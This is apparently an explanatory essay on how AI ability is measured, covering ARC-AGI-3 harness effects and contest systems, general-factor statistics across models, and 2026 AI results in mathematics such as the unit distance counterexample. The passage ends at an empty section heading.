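OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's score of 7.8% because the same model had beaten Pokémon FireRed and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the harness.

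After every action, the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so Sol had access to its recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each.

OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps Sol's reasoning and one that summarizes old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

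OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he thinks general settings are fair if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost. He objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. This distinction is sensible, since people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, and someone with severe amnesia might do badly at these games without being bad at reasoning.

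Some harnesses also help the model work out a game's rules, beyond preserving its memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. They reached about 99% with two of Anthropic's models, without changing any weights. However, when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model and kept the better result, a second chance the human testers didn't get. They also used the public games, which anyone can study while designing a harness. ARC Prize had already found that such harnesses can be erratic. One from a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

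Good notes don't fully explain the scores, because models using the same harness can score very differently. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) put two models in a harness that makes the model predict the result of each batch of moves. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and Sol scored 85.1%. Scores in the standard harness also differ widely between models, from less than 1% in March to 62.7% in September. So the models have really improved, and the harness determines how much of their ability the score reflects.

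The harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's table, which seems to use each model's higher result, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%.

### What the contest entrants did

Contest systems are easier to examine than commercial models because they have to run on modest hardware with no internet connection, and entrants must publish their methods to collect prize money. According to ARC Prize, the three leading ARC-AGI-3 entries as of June 2026 were all built on models with about 30 billion weights. The first-place entry, from a group called Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem. Its model writes a little code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.

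The other two teams showed a model screenshots and asked it for the next move. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model worse, and the third team got its best score by turning off most of the extra features it had built.

Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest with 72.56% on hidden games, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game with short runs of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. They learn in context, without adjusting any weights on the test games. Everything they learn about a game is therefore in their notes and the model's input.

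Frieder used reinforcement learning beforehand for one of the submissions in each contest, and credits the results to a combination of many design choices. Someone also had to decide that the agents should keep a list of rejected guesses. A system that discovered this habit itself would be more impressive, though people also learn a lot about keeping notes from teachers.

### How much was practice on similar puzzles?

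The hidden games are new, so no model can have memorized them from the public ones, but it may have practised on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could arrange such practice for the older grid puzzles. The developer would have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, almost every new one would be fairly similar to an earlier one.

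ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers represent in ARC-AGI. The model's training data clearly included ARC material. But the public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with a lot of discussion and code, so this doesn't show how much the model was trained on them or whether Google intended it.

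The most useful evidence on ARC-AGI-3 concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Fable-class models had scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3, and Kimi K3 was 30 points behind Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5's lead mostly disappeared on Witness, where it scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

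In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data for the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

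ARC Prize's results table also suggests that skill at these tests can be narrow. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and, by OpenAI's estimate, 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Both models beat most people at working out a rule from examples but do very badly when they have to find the examples themselves. A different harness might narrow the gap, but closing it would take a very large improvement.

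High scores could also come from a leak of the hidden games. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers, which it admits carries a small risk. The contest avoids this risk by running entries offline, on games that hardly anyone has seen, but entrants build their systems specifically for the test. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is therefore good evidence that a machine can learn hidden games without a leak, but much weaker evidence of general ability.

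Practice and fluid intelligence can both be part of the explanation, though. In the experiments on small networks, practice on enough different tasks produced a method that also worked on new ones. If developers did train their models on thousands of invented games, and the models then learned hidden games in fewer actions than people did, the practice gave them an ability to learn. As Chollet argued, even unlimited practice doesn't necessarily have that effect, but it probably has in these games. It's still uncertain how far the ability extends beyond small games with simple controls, and the Witness results suggest that in July it didn't extend very far.

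### What ARC Prize thinks the tests show

ARC Prize said in its technical report that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching people's efficiency on hidden games it had never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra has now done so, at least with a harness that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't consider this artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It describes the tests as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and expects to replace them as that gap changes.

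Chollet made a similar point after o3's success in 2024, writing that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes this remark and also objects that every grid puzzle has one correct answer and a simple rule that leads to it, so a system can succeed without having to explore. The games in ARC-AGI-3 largely meet the objection about exploring, but they still have a definite way to win.

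In March, ARC Prize also argued that reasoning models work only where the model already has enough knowledge and a machine can check the answers exactly, and that people are not limited in this way. This overstates the difference, since someone who knows no chemistry can't reason very far about it either. The later scores are also evidence against the idea that models need to know a subject well in advance, unless developers did train them on very many similar games.

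Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. ARC Prize said in advance that it would replace each version once machines passed it, so doing so is not necessarily moving the goalposts. Passing a version still shows that machines can do something they could not do a few months earlier.

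### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

A test can also keep the problem familiar but change the language in which the solver must write the solution. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave models algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages, which people invent mostly as jokes or challenges and hardly ever use. One well-known example has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark.

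A model trained on millions of programs in ordinary programming languages can easily write one that sorts a list. If it understands how sorting works, it should also be able to write one in an unfamiliar language once it has learned what the commands mean. It will fail if it has mostly learned what sorting programs look like. Han and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was too closely fitted to their training data and carried over only to a limited extent.

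The design has an advantage over ARC-AGI, because success in the ordinary language shows that the model can do the task in some form. But failure in the unfamiliar language may reflect a lack of fluency rather than a lack of understanding. A programmer who understands sorting may still make mistakes when writing it in a language made up of eight punctuation marks. Comparing models with programmers who are also new to the language and have the same manual would help. The experiments also predate the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so they are poor evidence about what today's systems can do.

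Han and colleagues blame the failure on pretraining, because they suspect that learning to predict text ties a model's reasoning to particular pieces of knowledge. They propose starting instead from random weights, with reinforcement learning on invented tasks. The model would learn to reason first and would look up facts in a separate memory. On this view, training on narrow tasks can lead to flexible reasoning, but it should come before training on text, not after it as in current practice.

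## Statistical studies of ability across many tests

Language models that score higher than others in mathematics usually score higher in programming and general knowledge too, although a few models do very well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3. People show a similar pattern across subjects, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single general ability explains it. The debate matters for machines because separately trained skills could produce the same pattern.

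### The general factor in people

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at imagining how a shape would look from another side. A correlation measures the strength of such a link. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if people who are good at one thing tend to be bad at the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of mental tests.

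The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed an explanation in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). In his theory, a test score depends partly on a general factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. The correlation between a test and *g* is the test's loading. If *g* is the only thing that two tests share, then

correlation between the tests = loading of the first × loading of the second

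Nobody can measure *g* directly, but the correlations among three tests are enough to work out each test's loading on it. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.64. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, so vocabulary's loading is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles.

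Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (how much people's scores differ) that the factor accounts for. In this invented example, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. In real studies of people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

A fourth test can show that the theory is wrong. If its loading were 0.5, for example, it would have to correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If no loading gives the observed correlations, one factor isn't enough. Factor analysis extends this to any number of tests. A computer searches for a few factors, and a loading for each test on each factor, that reproduce the table of correlations reasonably well.

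Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most. This method gives higher percentages because the total also includes some of the variation specific to each test. For the three tests above, it would give 66% instead of 50%.

### Dice with no general factor

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that correlations can fit Spearman's theory even when there is no general factor. His ten "tests" were totals of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 were shared by up to five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class. The scores easily passed Spearman's check for a general factor.

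The expected correlation between two of these tests is

number of shared dice ÷ √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation should be 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson chose which dice to share, but random overlaps can also produce correlations, so a mind would not need such a convenient arrangement. The textbook chapter *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, uses random overlaps. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, such as facts, habits and tricks, and each test draws on 400 of them at random. A second test will use about 40% of the first test's 400 elements, or 160. The correlation is then 160 ÷ √(400 × 400), or 0.4. If the tests draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the elements, the correlation is about √(*p*₁ × *p*₂).

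This is the same as √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, so a test that uses a share *p* of the elements looks like a test with a loading of √*p* on a general factor. If vocabulary draws on 64% of the elements, arithmetic on 49% and puzzles on 36%, their correlations will be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, as in the example with *g*. In this version, a person with a high "general factor" is someone with many good elements.

The weak point is that a typical test would have to draw on nearly half of all the elements to produce the correlations found in people, which seems a lot for a vocabulary test. This is less strange if the elements include things that every test requires, such as understanding the instructions and not giving up.

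Thomson concluded only that Spearman's mathematics couldn't establish general ability, not that general ability is a fiction. Nearly a century later, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary still described Spearman's and Thomson's models as "statistically indistinguishable" in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), although the models imply very different things about how the brain works.

### Abilities that help each other grow

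A third explanation, called mutualism, is that separate abilities help each other develop. For example, children who read a lot learn new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) shows that abilities that help each other in this way will end up correlated, even without a general ability or shared elements.

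In a simplified version with two abilities, each one grows until

final level = its own limit + *m* × final level of the other ability

Here *m* is the strength of the help. If *m* is 0.25 and a child's own limits are 10 for vocabulary and 10 for reading, both abilities will reach 13.3. If another child's limits are 12 and 10, vocabulary will reach 15.5 and reading 13.9. The second child reads better only because of a better vocabulary. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the final abilities will correlate at 2*m* ÷ (1 + *m*²), or 0.47, which is about the usual figure for people.

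To tell the three explanations apart, researchers have to look at how abilities change:

- If *g* is a single ability, improving it should raise scores on every test in proportion to the loadings. Practice that only improves a specific skill should not help with other tests.
- If Thomson is right, practice on one test should immediately help with others, to the extent that they use the same elements. Thorndike and Woodworth expected the same.
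- If mutualism is right, an improvement in one ability should gradually spread to others, and correlations should be weaker in young children than in older ones.

Brain-training studies have found almost no far transfer, which is some evidence against mutualism, though a few hours of practice may be too little to start a slow process, and most of those studies trained adults. Neural networks would be easier to study because researchers could add text on one subject partway through training and test the model every few days to see which other scores rise, and when.

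### The general factor in language models

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat each language model like a person taking a set of tests. Most of these studies find one dominant factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed models that had only been pretrained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from a larger and more recent group of models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete scores for only 19 models, but also studied how the pattern changed over time. By contrast, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, none of them dominant.

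| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Most of these percentages are much higher than those for people, but they depend heavily on the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. Three of those nine were groups of general-knowledge questions that correlated at 0.98 or more, and including nearly the same test three times makes any factor look more general. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were rather alike, and point out that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people,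 compared with an average of 0.73 for the models. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, partly because none of their tests measured fluid intelligence well.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used a more varied set of tests, including computer use, video and a factory-building game, and found that the largest component accounted for about half the variance in scores.

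Burnell and colleagues' three factors were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor. The results also differ less from those of the other studies than they appear to, because the three factors correlated positively with each other and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. One could describe the same data as a general factor with three narrower ones beneath it.

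Epoch AI also uses the pattern to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except near 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's list of leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 has an index score of 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 has 162. This single number predicts most of the actual benchmark scores well, which is evidence of a general factor. The existence of the index is not itself evidence, because the method assumes a single scale.

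### Bigger budgets and shared targets

If a researcher gave vocabulary and arithmetic tests to all the students in a school, aged six to sixteen, the scores would correlate very strongly. Most of the correlation would come from age, so IQ tests compare people with others of the same age. Many studies of language models make no similar correction for size and training, although models differ enormously in both.

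Suppose 20 small models score around 30% on every test and 20 large ones score around 80%, with random differences of about 5 points among models of the same size. Within each group, skill at mathematics is unrelated to skill at programming, but across all 40 models the two skills correlate at about 0.96.

Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained the same way, the general component rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of weights. Size therefore accounts for only about 29% of the variation in that factor, but they had no data on how much text each model had learned from.

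Models also improve over time. Krakauer removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's release date, and the largest component fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large. This adjustment doesn't remove the effect of size, because developers often release large and small models in the same month.

Using more computing power to train a model to predict text improves its scores on nearly all the tests, which supports the view that training on one simple task can build a wide range of abilities. But it doesn't show that these abilities share a common core, because in Thomson's model a longer training run could improve the scores by supplying more elements.

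Developers also aim to improve the same wide range of abilities, which can make scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability needs its own data and work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want models that can do everything. A company in this world that hires one team to improve its model's mathematics and another to improve its legal advice would see both scores rise, even if neither team's work helped the other.

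The second-largest component in Epoch AI's data was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, while several OpenAI models were at the bottom. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. That fits the contingent world, but Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

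A better test would be to give the models an unusual task that no developer had trained for and see whether the general factor predicted their scores. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialized. The largest component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers trying different designs after a period of similar approaches. This is plausible, but with seven models in each group, one or two unusual ones could make a large difference. A second factor was also too weak to be statistically significant in either group.

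He also subtracted the general component from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 pairs of tests then correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Because the five tests had almost equal weights, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its general level on some tests must be below it on others. This restriction makes the correlations average about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

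After the subtraction, scores in graduate-level science still correlated positively with scores in competition mathematics (0.59), but negatively with scores in school mathematics (−0.80). This suggests that some models are better at hard problems than their scores on easy ones would predict, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Uneven profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can be brilliant at mathematics without being good at everything, despite the correlations between test scores. The paper scored models on the broad abilities that psychologists measure in people. It defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult in both range and skill, and divided this into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

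GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. A person with this profile could pass a university exam and not remember it later that day.

A total of 57% doesn't show how uneven the scores are. A system that scored 57% on all ten abilities would get the same total as one that scored 95% on six and 0% on the other four. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the scores in a way that shows the imbalance. One simple way to do this is to take the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is 57% for the first system and 0% for the second.

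Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, and the harness around a model can now store notes for it, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Whether such notes count as memory is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying abilities because a system may work around a weakness on ordinary tasks. A person who can't form new memories might manage quite well with a notebook, but a doctor would still diagnose a memory problem.

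Uneven profiles are compatible with a strong general factor, because a correlation depends only on how models differ from one another. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on mathematics, and 2%, 3% and 4% on a memory test. The correlation is a perfect 1, although all three do very badly on the memory test. If they all scored 0% on it, their scores would not vary, and the test could not be included in the analysis.

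### From many models to one

More expensive cars tend to have better brakes, quieter engines and better radios. A statistician who rated a thousand cars on these features would find a strong general factor, closely related to price. But price isn't a part of the car, and fitting better brakes doesn't improve the radio.

Correlations between tests can't be calculated from a single model, because it has only one score on each test. The general factor describes how a group of models differ. A group could have a strong general factor even if every model in it were a collection of unrelated specialized systems, as long as some developers had built better systems for every field. Conversely, a hundred copies of one very flexible model, each with a little extra practice in a different subject, would show almost no general factor, because their general ability would be the same.

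The factor is still useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used simple tests and data from weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. But such predictions are only reliable for models trained in similar ways.

To find out whether a model's skills in mathematics and programming depend on the same ability, researchers have to change one skill and measure the effect on the other, or look for circuits the network uses for both.

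## What leading systems have done in mathematics, research and forecasting

People who doubt that repetition can produce human-like thinking often point to insight, the sudden ability to see a problem in a new way. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for decades, which raises the question of whether this required insight. The evidence comes from studying finished systems, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those systems were trained on.

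### Insight and step-by-step procedures

In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat argues that step-by-step procedures generally can't solve insight problems, or are extremely tedious if they can, because the solver has to abandon the obvious way of looking at the problem and find another. In one of his examples, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and the solver must work out how many socks to take out to be certain of a matching pair. The answer is three, because there are only two colours. The ratio is irrelevant, but many people start by calculating with it.

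Roitblat thinks insight problems are especially hard for machine learning. Most learning algorithms depend on measuring how close they are to the goal, but there may be no sign of progress on an insight problem until it is nearly solved.

An "extremely tedious" method can still be practical for a computer. A program could solve the sock problem by listing every draw of two socks and then every draw of three, without seeing the problem differently. On harder problems the list becomes too long, so the program needs some sense of which possibilities to try first.

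Reinforcement learning doesn't always need a measure of progress either, because the grader can score just the final answer. A model can't learn this way from an insight problem it never solves, but solving other problems might teach it to try several ways of looking at a new one. A good test of this would be a famous problem that people had been looking at in the wrong way.

### Dots one inch apart

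Suppose someone wants to draw nine dots so that as many pairs as possible are exactly an inch apart. A row gives 8 such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of such pairs grows as the number of dots, *n*, increases.

Erdős used a finer grid. If neighboring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, each dot is an inch from the dots five steps away along its row or column. It is also an inch from the dots three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A dot far from the edge then has 12 partners instead of 4. Better spacings give more partners, but the number grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

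In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, *n* dots can be arranged to give at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014, and by July the best known value was about 0.036. With that value, multiplying the number of dots by about 250 million doubles the average number of partners per dot. The effect is tiny, but Erdős had conjectured that no fixed δ above zero would work for infinitely many values of *n*.

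The proof starts from the reason Erdős's grid works. One can treat a dot that is *a* steps across and *b* steps up as the number *a* + *b*i, where i² = −1. Some ordinary primes then split into two factors:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying a factor from one line by a factor from the other gives a step of length √65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which point in different directions. With *t* such primes, there are 2^*t* ways to choose the factors, so a product of many primes gives many steps of equal length.

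The mathematician Terence Tao gives a rough formula for all constructions of this kind on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026):

number of pairs ≈ *n*^(1 + log 2 ÷ log *T*)

Here *T* is the typical size of the primes. The extra exponent is 0.15 if the primes are around 100 and 0.05 if they are around a million. Erdős needed more primes as *n* grew, so *T* grew too and the extra exponent shrank towards zero.

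OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. In place of *a* + *b*i, it used numbers that need *D* coordinates instead of two. A prime can split into as many as *D* factors in such a system, so raising *D* gives more steps of equal length without using larger primes. The number of dots can then grow forever while the extra exponent stays above zero. (It is much smaller than Tao's formula suggests, because the formula leaves out several losses.)

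Factorization can fail badly as *D* grows. The model avoided this by using a Golod–Shafarevich tower, a construction from the 1960s that supplies number systems of ever higher *D* in which the failure stays limited. It then projected the *D*-dimensional grid onto a two-dimensional plane.

### Search, recombination or a new idea

The proof connects geometry with a distant part of number theory, and people often take such connections as a sign of insight. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. A collection of separate specialist systems might have needed an additional mechanism to notice that a question about dots was also a question about number systems.

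Mathematicians disagree about how original the idea was. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents the proof and the reactions of nine mathematicians. Arul Shankar thought the proof showed AI models having "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom called the construction a natural but very difficult generalization of Erdős's grid, and Tao called it a heavily modified version of the grid. Tao also described a weaker construction, found later with Anthropic's Mythos model, that falls between the grid and the first construction. He could easily imagine people or machines finding the weaker one first and then improving it.

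Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but "just executed like an amazing mathematician" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

Mathematicians have good explanations for why people missed it. Bloom points out that someone would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the right part of number theory. Sawin adds that anyone who tried a single new number system would have got the same result as Erdős, with no hint that raising *D* would help. Jacob Tsimerman did try to build a counterexample from number systems and thought of raising *D*, but he saw it as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

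In its reasoning, the model remarks that a very high *D* might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". This is very close to what Roitblat means by seeing a problem anew. But the reasoning also shows the model quickly trying ideas from many fields until it reached this one. It seems to have found a new way of looking at the problem by searching for one, which Roitblat's contrast between insight and procedure doesn't allow for. OpenAI released only an edited version of the reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how much the model searched.

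Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much insight a proof needs. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them finish the proof. If the hints are *k* bits long and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try every possibility. Ten bits of hints correspond to about a thousand possibilities, and forty bits to about a trillion. Gowers guesses that this proof needed only short hints, such as "look for a counterexample", "generalize the grid" and "raise *D* but keep the primes small". A patient searcher who knows a lot of mathematics has a big advantage on such problems. Gowers thinks the best proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need much longer hints because it used several surprising ideas.

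Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues have already used the same technique on another problem, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). The conjecture was that, for any large set of numbers, the number of different sums and the number of different products can't both be well below the maximum. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have only 19 different sums but 42 different products.

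The result is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood warns that one success doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also thinks a group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one.

### A map that repeats itself

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps made from polynomials, formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It implies that if such a map never sends neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends distant points to the same place either. Other kinds of maps can behave differently. On the floor plan of a spiral staircase, for example, neighbouring steps are in different places, but steps one full turn apart are at the same spot, so the spot alone doesn't identify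 the step.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. It sends each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check part of it by hand. The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. The other part is to confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around each point, is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, neighbouring points never go to the same point.

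In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao argues that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample. For the determinant to be the same everywhere, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, but each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, as when (*x* − 1) times (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). Using (*x* − 2) or (*x* − 3) as the linear part can give the same cubic, so three different inputs lead to one output. But a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so if we know which root came from the linear part, we can keep track of it. The multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes but not overall, like the staircase.

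The counterexample also requires restricting the inputs so that they form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one particular restriction works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

This explanation uses ideas from algebra and geometry that specialists in the conjecture would know, so the result does less to connect distant fields than the one about dots. It is also harder to classify, because the finished formula would be the same whether Fable used the geometric picture, which would be a real insight, or adjusted formulas with a good sense of which ones looked promising, which would be more like skilled search. A person also chose the problem. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with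 prompting the question.

### A proof about every possible method

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he thought the model had proved Erdős right and spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A computer might find one by trying lots of things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

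A November 2026 result about matrices doesn't offer the same reassurance. Matrices are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly, including when they run neural networks. The usual way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method repeatedly on blocks of a larger matrix reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually.

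OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying matrices in October with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and proved in November that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The November proof has to rule out every possible method, including undiscovered ones, so it could not have come from finding a single example by luck.

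This fits Gowers's prediction in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. The proof may not have needed a new concept, because mathematicians sometimes prove that something is impossible by combining known tools in a long argument. But it shows that AI can do well at more than finding counterexamples.

### Research questions with no answer key

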